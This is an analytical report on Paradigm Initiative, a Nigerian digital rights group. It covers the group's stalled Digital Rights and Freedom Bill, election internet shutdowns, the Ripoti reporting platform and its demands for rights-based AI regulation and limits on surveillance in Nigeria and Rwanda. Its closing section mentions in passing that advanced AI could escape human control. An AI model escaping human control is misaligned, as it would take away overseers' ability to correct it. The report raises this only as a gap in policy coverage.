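PIN and its coalition conceived the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill to protect people online rather than create new crimes. It had its first reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in April 2016 and passed its second reading that June, according to Nigeria Communications Week (2016). Both chambers later passed it. On 20 March 2019, the Senate president read out President Buhari's refusal to sign it (Channels Television, *Buhari Declines Assent To Digital Rights And Freedom Bill, Four Others*, 2019).

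Buhari wrote in his letter that the bill covered "too many technical subjects" and dealt with none of them extensively. Other bills already covered surveillance, interception and data protection, and he suggested limiting this one to human rights online. ICIR's *Buhari refuses to assent Digital Rights Bill, four others* quotes the letter. He may have had other reasons for refusing, but this was a reasonable criticism of the drafting, and PIN seems to have accepted part of it. In Techpoint Africa's *Your online freedom is at risk*, Sesan explains that a revised bill later in 2019 no longer focused on data protection because a separate bill did.

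That version didn't become law either. The bill returned as HB 1739 (MyJoyOnline's *Nigerian Digital Rights and Freedom Bill reintroduced*), and by November 2025 it had passed only its first reading, a formal step that usually involves no debate. It was further from becoming law than in June 2016. It has also grown again. The Guardian Nigeria's *Minors’ protection tops as stakeholders discuss proposed bill on digital rights* lists data protection, cybersecurity, online safety and AI governance among the bill's subjects, so the current president could raise the same objection.

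PIN and two partners went through the draft with legislators at a retreat in Lagos that month. Participants agreed to bring together the many pending technology bills for review and to check this bill against the Cybercrimes Act and the Data Protection Act, according to Paradigm Initiative's *Legislators’ Retreat on Strengthening Nigeria’s Digital Future through Rights-Based Legislation* (2026). They set no date for a vote, and the current National Assembly ends in mid-2027.

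As a fallback, PIN proposes a national action plan, a government programme that would not need an act of parliament. PIN argues for it in *Assessing the Need for a National Action Plan on Digital Rights*, drawing on a review of Nigerian law, a survey and interviews. Protections are scattered across many laws, it is unclear which institution is responsible for what, and many people who know their rights don't know where to complain. The plan would run in short cycles, coordinate the existing rules and prepare for a binding law. PIN and Nigeria's National Human Rights Commission met officials and civil society groups in September 2025 to work on a first draft (Salisu (2025)).

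The plan is easier to adopt than the bill because it commits the government to less. A president who dislikes the bill could adopt the plan, take credit for it and leave the law unchanged. PIN is aware of this and insists in its study that the plan should be a step towards legislation, not a replacement for it.

### Shutdowns, surveillance and Ripoti

Londa records shutdowns in 2025 in countries including Tanzania, Cameroon, Togo and Kenya. PIN and its partners had sent open letters about the elections in Cameroon and Tanzania beforehand, but both governments still restricted access. In a November 2025 press statement, PIN put the cost of Tanzania's blackout and its continuing block on X at over $238 million. In January 2026, PIN condemned an election shutdown in Uganda.

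Paradigm Initiative's best evidence that advocacy can work comes from South Sudan, where the government lifted an order restricting social media in 2025 after a coalition that included PIN wrote to it. PIN says this protected more than a million users, but it reached that number by adding 739,000 Facebook users to 324,000 TikTok users, many of whom must be the same people. The larger problem is that PIN's evidence for its influence is that the letter came before the reversal. That makes some influence plausible, but the government may have had other reasons, and PIN concedes that such reversals "involve multiple dynamics".

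PIN has achieved less on surveillance. It published a report on surveillance technologies in 2024 and covers the subject in its police training, but it lost its main court challenge to state access to communications, the Cybercrimes Act case. Part of the difficulty is that people under surveillance, unlike those cut off by a shutdown, rarely know it is happening and so cannot report it.

Ripoti has the same blind spot. The platform received 111 reports in 2025, and PIN and its partners verified 97 of them, an increase of 80% on the year before. They came from ten countries. Illegal access to or misuse of personal data accounted for 38% of documented cases, and network disruptions for 18%.

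These figures can't show how common violations are or whether they are increasing. People report to Ripoti only if they have heard of it, trust it and can get online, which they can't do during a blackout. A shutdown that affects millions and a stolen password may each produce one report. PIN attributes the increase in reports partly to better verification and growing trust. Verification makes it more likely that each of the 97 incidents happened, but they still aren't a representative sample of violations in Africa. Ripoti is much more useful for finding individual cases worth pursuing, as it did with Araka.

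### Two resolutions from the African Commission

PIN's statements and shadow reports to the African Commission are most useful when the Commission has said something specific that PIN can hold governments to, as it has in two recent resolutions. Resolution 573, from 2023, calls on states to limit communications surveillance to targeted cases that are authorised by law and based on reasonable suspicion of a serious crime. It also repeats the Declaration's requirement that an independent judge approve surveillance in advance. Resolution 580, from 2024, calls on states not to shut down the internet before, during or after elections.

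Both are more precise than the Charter but, like the Declaration, are not binding. Resolution 580 did not stop Tanzania, Cameroon or Uganda from restricting access around elections within two years of its adoption. It may matter more in court, where a judge can use it to interpret the Charter.

### Sesan on civic space, and the governments' case

Sesan expects things to get worse. In his interview with CIVICUS, he argues that people went online to debate and organise because doing so in person had become harder, and that governments followed them there. Officials fear videos of repression and evidence of electoral fraud, so they shut platforms down or use them to track activists. He says governments copy one another's methods and pass laws that make abuses legal.

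In Kenya, the government charged more than 75 people, mostly young people and digital activists, with terrorism-related offences after protests, according to Paradigm Initiative's *Digital Rights Quarterly* (2026). In Nigeria, the Senate has been considering a bill to regulate organisations that receive foreign aid, which Human Rights Watch considers a threat to civic space in *Nigeria foreign aid bill endangers civil society* (2026). The bill would probably apply to Paradigm Initiative, which depends on foreign donors.

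Sesan overstates how closely technology companies cooperate with governments. He says social media platforms are now "aligned with governments" because cooperating is easier than risking a ban. Some surely do cooperate for that reason, but Twitter deleted a post by Nigeria's president in 2021 and was then blocked in the country for seven months.

Governments usually cite security or public order to justify restrictions, and human rights law accepts both as legitimate aims. A restriction must also be based on clear law (legality), be needed to achieve its aim (necessity) and do no more harm than the aim justifies (proportionality).

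The Twitter ban did badly on all of these. Nigeria's information minister cited persistent use of the platform for activities "capable of undermining Nigeria's corporate existence". The digital rights group EFF and its partners argued that the ban had no basis in any law or court order (EFF's *Nigerian Twitter ban declared unlawful* (2022)). Even if a law had allowed it, blocking Twitter nationwide for seven months would have been a disproportionate response to a threat the minister barely described.

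Kenya's blocks on Telegram during exams are harder to judge. The purpose was presumably to stop cheating, which is legitimate, and blocking one app does less harm than an internet blackout. But the blocks cut off every user because of a few candidates and sellers of exam papers, and the authorities could have first tried to get particular channels removed.

Zambia's parliament passed two cyber laws in April 2025 to deal with rising cyber threats. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and civil society groups, accepts that aim in its *GNI Statement on Zambia’s new Cyber Laws* (2025) but says that the public had little input and that the laws endanger privacy and free expression. A statute with clear terms goes some way towards legality, but the government still has to justify each use of it.

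The security argument for shutdowns is strongest where armed groups are killing people, as in Zamfara, the site of the disputed 2025 disruption. A government might reasonably want to stop kidnappers from coordinating by phone. But Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, has said while arguing for more coverage that bandits bounce calls off multiple towers and prefer largely unconnected areas, Nigeria Communications Week reports. If he is right, switching off local networks would do little to stop the bandits and would leave residents unable to call for help.

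## What does Paradigm Initiative want from AI policy in Africa?

Paradigm Initiative wants African governments to check AI systems for harm to human rights before using them, and to give courts, legislatures and independent regulators real power over them afterwards. Most governments have so far concentrated on national AI strategies, which set goals but are usually not binding. Paradigm Initiative's Londa 2025 reports that 17 African countries have a strategy, citing the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. Kenya, Zambia and Zimbabwe produced theirs in 2025, amid concerns that they had involved too few stakeholders.

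Egypt published its second AI strategy, for 2025 to 2030. The first, from 2021, was mainly about development, while the new one also says that AI must respect human rights and protect privacy. PIN sees this change as following the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, which makes human rights part of AI governance but isn't binding either.

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 countries on a 12-point scale for how far they had carried out AI policy. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with a budget, laws or monitoring. Egypt and Ethiopia were among the highest scorers, and both governments treat their critics harshly, so a high score does not indicate how a state will use AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI, whose first edition covered 138 countries in 2024, likewise concluded that having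 AI governance frameworks does not make a country's use of AI responsible.

Nigeria does not yet have binding AI rules. Its final AI strategy, published in September 2025, sets goals for economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership up to 2029, according to the OECD. The proposed rules are in the National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill, which deals largely with electronic contracts, signatures and public services. Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, said in July 2026 that the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks (THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026)). He said it sorts AI systems into four or five categories, with different requirements for each.

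That timetable was probably too optimistic. In September, allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) still described the country's AI policies as unfinished and warned that the technology might arrive before they were ready. The government had already launched an AI service in May called GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people use public services in languages including English, Hausa and Igbo. The company Publica AI built it with the communications ministry, the national AI research centre and Meta.

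Until the bill passes, Nigerians must rely mostly on data protection law. Godwin Agaba Ochube argues in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) that this law governs what happens to people's data but largely doesn't cover biased decisions by AI systems. He is broadly right, though the Data Protection Act gives people some protection against important decisions that a computer makes alone.

### The demands

Paradigm Initiative sets out most of its demands in the recommendations that close each country chapter of Londa. For Nigeria, it wants a compulsory human rights impact assessment for surveillance technology, including drones and AI systems, as well as open procurement and oversight by parliament and the courts. It also wants companies to carry out their own assessments before they release an AI system or enter a partnership with the government. This requirement would cover a service like GovGuide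 as well as a camera network.

In the Rwanda chapter, PIN says the government should set clear limits on AI surveillance and tell people, in plain Kinyarwanda, when an AI system plays a part in decisions that significantly affect them. It says people should also be able to learn how the system reached a decision and who checked it. PIN also wants an independent body to supervise AI in government and business, and public consultations that give journalists, academics and civil society a say in what the state buys.

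An impact assessment is the most practical of these ideas. Before a police force installs facial recognition, for example, someone would have to work out whom it might harm, whether a less intrusive method would do, and what safeguards it needs. But PIN doesn't specify who would do the assessment in Nigeria, whether the public could read it, or whether a bad result would stop the project.

Rwanda shows why those details matter. Its data protection law already requires an assessment for high-risk processing of sensitive data. The government is introducing a digital identity system that links each person's national number to fingerprints, iris scans and facial images in a central database. PIN's researcher found no published assessment of the system. The government may have done one privately, but people outside government cannot check its reasoning.

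PIN welcomes the aim of Nigeria's bill to regulate AI according to risk, but objects that the bill gives the regulator sweeping powers, attaches penalties to vague directives and would weaken checks and balances by overriding other rules. This is a serious objection, since a company can't obey a directive whose meaning it has to guess, and a regulator with that much discretion could use it selectively. But AI changes too fast for parliament to write every rule into a statute. PIN wants to keep the bill, add safeguards and limit the regulator's discretion. Salisu has conceded that the 78-page text has flaws and will need further review, so these changes may be possible even after it passes.

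### AI surveillance in Rwanda and Nigeria

The police in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, use facial recognition with CCTV cameras in public places. According to Londa, this helps them manage crowds and quickly identify people involved in incidents or investigations. The researcher, who cites the national police's own website, worries that the cameras collect biometric data on a large scale in a country with few institutions independent enough to question how the security services use it.

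The evidence on social media monitoring is weaker. The same chapter describes systems that use AI to search posts for harmful or subversive speech, and warns that they could help silence dissent. This is plausible given Rwanda's record of tapping phones and arresting critics, but the chapter doesn't name a system, the agency that runs it or anyone who got into trouble because of it.

The Rwandan government has a serious reason to worry about incitement because of the 1994 genocide. Global Voices links that history to a strategy of monitoring and dismantling opposition through cyber-surveillance, threats and violence, and treats the spread of CCTV through Kigali's neighbourhoods as an extension of that strategy. Cameras used to catch thieves can also record who attends an opposition meeting. The limits PIN wants would have to separate those uses, for example by requiring a judge's approval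 before officers search for a particular face.

PIN offers weak evidence for its conclusion that Nigeria is turning to automated surveillance on a large scale. It cites a private security company's agreement to use surveillance drones and a tender for AI surveillance software at the Corporate Affairs Commission, the government's company registry. The drone deal is between two companies, and a tender doesn't show what the registry bought or whom it would monitor.

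Spending figures are better evidence. CIPESA, a Uganda-based technology policy group, examined "smart city" systems in 11 African countries. These systems connect thousands of cameras to central command centres and add tools such as number-plate readers and facial recognition. CIPESA's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* puts known investment at more than $470 million in Nigeria, $456 million in Mauritius and $219 million in Kenya. The true amounts are probably higher because governments often keep surveillance budgets secret. That secrecy is also the best argument for PIN's demand for open procurement, because legislatures need to see contracts to question them.

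### What earns points for AI

PIN ties the Score Index's indicator on national AI strategies to Principle 39(6) of the Declaration, but that principle covers internet intermediaries such as social media platforms and search engines. Under it, states must ensure that these companies' use of AI and algorithms is compatible with human rights law and doesn't infringe free expression or access to information. CGLJ's *New ACHPR Declaration on Freedom of Expression & Access to Information* also lists this among states' duties regarding intermediaries.

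A government could do a lot to meet this duty without an AI strategy. It could require platforms to explain how they rank and remove posts and to let users appeal to a person, and it could give an independent regulator the power to check that they comply. Publishing a good strategy wouldn't guarantee any of these measures. The Declaration has no principle on national AI strategies, and PIN presumably chose Principle 39(6) because it mentions AI.

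The 2025 justification for Nigeria's score of 4 lists a national strategy, a research centre for AI and robotics, and a bill to regulate AI. None of these restrained a platform or a government agency in 2025. The table counts the bill in Nigeria's favour, though the chapter describes the bill's structure as risky.

Rwanda's score fell from 5 to 4. In the printed justification, the researcher praises the country for adopting an AI policy early, attracting foreign companies and bringing in leading universities, but doesn't explain the drop. On the scale printed with Rwanda's scores, a 5 means no concerns at all, so a 4 fits the chapter's criticism of AI surveillance better, though it is still a high score. The researcher doesn't mention surveillance as a reason for the drop.

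Facial recognition doesn't clearly lower a country's score anywhere else in the index either. The closest indicator covers interference with private communications, and Rwanda's score of 1 on it is for phone tapping. A government could therefore install facial recognition cameras across its capital without losing any of its points for AI.

The AI indicator mostly measures whether a country has policy documents such as an AI strategy. These have some value, because campaigners can cite a strategy that mentions human rights, as Egypt's does, when they press ministers. But if PIN wants the score to reflect protection, it could assess countries against its own demands. Published impact assessments, a public list of the AI systems that government agencies use, and a regulator that has taken enforcement action would all be more informative than a strategy.

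### The case for building capacity first

African governments have a good reason to put money and attention into building AI. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, made the argument in January 2026 when he announced a national AI centre at the University of Jos. He said Nigeria should not remain a passive consumer of AI or simply accept rules made elsewhere. Channels TV's *Nigeria's AI journey gains momentum, hits global top 35 for policy* (2026) reports that he also wants Nigerian universities to develop local data instead of depending on imported models trained on foreign data.

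PIN agrees with part of this. In Londa, it praises N-ATLAS, an open-source language model that the government and Awarri, a Lagos start-up, developed for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. CIPESA's study of AI and democracy in 14 African countries, which Nanfuka (2025) introduces in *State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report*, also covers the technology's promise, along with the ways it disrupts civic space.

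Regulation also depends on capacity. A regulator with no engineers can't test a facial recognition system, and an assessment by people who don't understand the technology may be only a formality. A small state might reasonably train specialists before it tries to supervise every company that uses AI.

But that doesn't justify delaying rules for the most dangerous uses. Asking a judge to approve a facial recognition search takes little technical knowledge and wouldn't slow down work on a Yoruba language model. Rwanda also gives reason to doubt that safeguards will follow once a country has built up expertise. It has a national AI policy, a Carnegie Mellon University campus and a technology centre run with the World Economic Forum, but PIN's researcher still found no clear limits on AI surveillance.

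### Has anyone adopted PIN's proposals?

PIN has worked on AI since at least 2021, when it mapped the organisations that build, use or regulate AI in Nigeria. It published a policy brief on Kenya in 2022, and in 2025 it compared AI laws and policies in seven countries, including Rwanda, Uganda and Mauritius. It also trains journalists, lawyers and teachers to use AI responsibly. AI and emerging technologies was one of six tracks at PIN's 2025 conference, where participants urged it to make AI a priority.

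Paradigm Initiative (PIN) claims its clearest influence in Nigeria. It says in *AI Work at Paradigm Initiative* that a white paper adopted by the National Information Technology Development Agency reflects PIN's expertise on AI. PIN mentions the white paper alongside its work on a framework for online harms, and doesn't identify a passage it wrote or a proposal the agency accepted. Even if the claim is right, PIN influenced a statement of policy that creates no legal duties.

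PIN has lobbied other governments with fewer visible results. It urged Zimbabwe to involve the public more in AI governance, but Londa's overview still reports concerns about consultation on Zimbabwe's strategy. After a 2025 meeting in Abidjan, PIN published a brief asking Côte d'Ivoire to base its AI policy on human rights and incorporate the African Union's continental strategy. PIN doesn't list any change that followed. It also doesn't list a submission on the continental strategy itself, so it seems to have used that document mainly as a standard for national governments.

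PIN's best opportunity to influence AI policy may have been at the African Commission. In a 2021 resolution, the Commission called for a study of how AI, robotics and other new technologies affect human rights. Two commissioners led the study, one of them Topsy-Sonoo, the Special Rapporteur (Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria's *Have your say*). PIN was part of a regional expert group that reviewed the draft in 2024. The Commission then revised it and invited public comments until 8 May 2025 (Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa*). PIN doesn't record which changes it proposed, so its effect on the text is hard to trace. The study could still matter to PIN because the Commission might later use it to write standards on AI that are more precise than Principle 39(6).

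PIN answered the UN human rights office's call for evidence on AI and business. It also took part in the WSIS+20 review, which looked back at 20 years of UN commitments on the information society. PIN says its submissions to the review covered AI, but its statement on the second revised draft was about human rights and surveillance more generally. In that statement, *Paradigm Initiative Submissions on WSIS+20 Revision 2*, Thobekile Matimbe asked negotiators to restore an explicit reference to privacy and other rights from an earlier draft. She also wanted surveillance companies to assess their effects on human rights, as the UN's Global Digital Compact already provides. PIN lists its participation in the review among its AI work, but the list doesn't include any wording that negotiators accepted.

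Sesan's personal views on AI are less clear than PIN's. He presumably supports Londa's recommendations, since he is its chief editor, and he was listed in 2024 on an international panel on AI auditing standards, which fits PIN's interest in outside checks. Neither fact shows that he has a distinct AI programme of his own.

### Present uses and advanced AI

PIN deals almost entirely with AI that governments and companies already use. Besides surveillance, its work covers children's data in schools and AI in newsrooms and legal practice. Londa also describes manipulated videos from Rwanda's 2024 election campaign, which showed President Paul Kagame joining in popular TikTok dances. PIN's list of its AI work does not mention the risks that more advanced systems may pose, such as helping people build weapons or escaping human control.

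This is a sensible choice for a small human rights organisation. Nigerians and Rwandans already live with the cameras and databases, and PIN knows how to challenge a government over them. Some of its proposals would also be useful for governing advanced AI, especially an independent regulator with authority over private companies. But people doing a human rights impact assessment usually start from a known use and consider whom it could hurt. They wouldn't necessarily discover that a general-purpose model could carry out a cyberattack. Finding that out takes technical testing, which PIN has not proposed.
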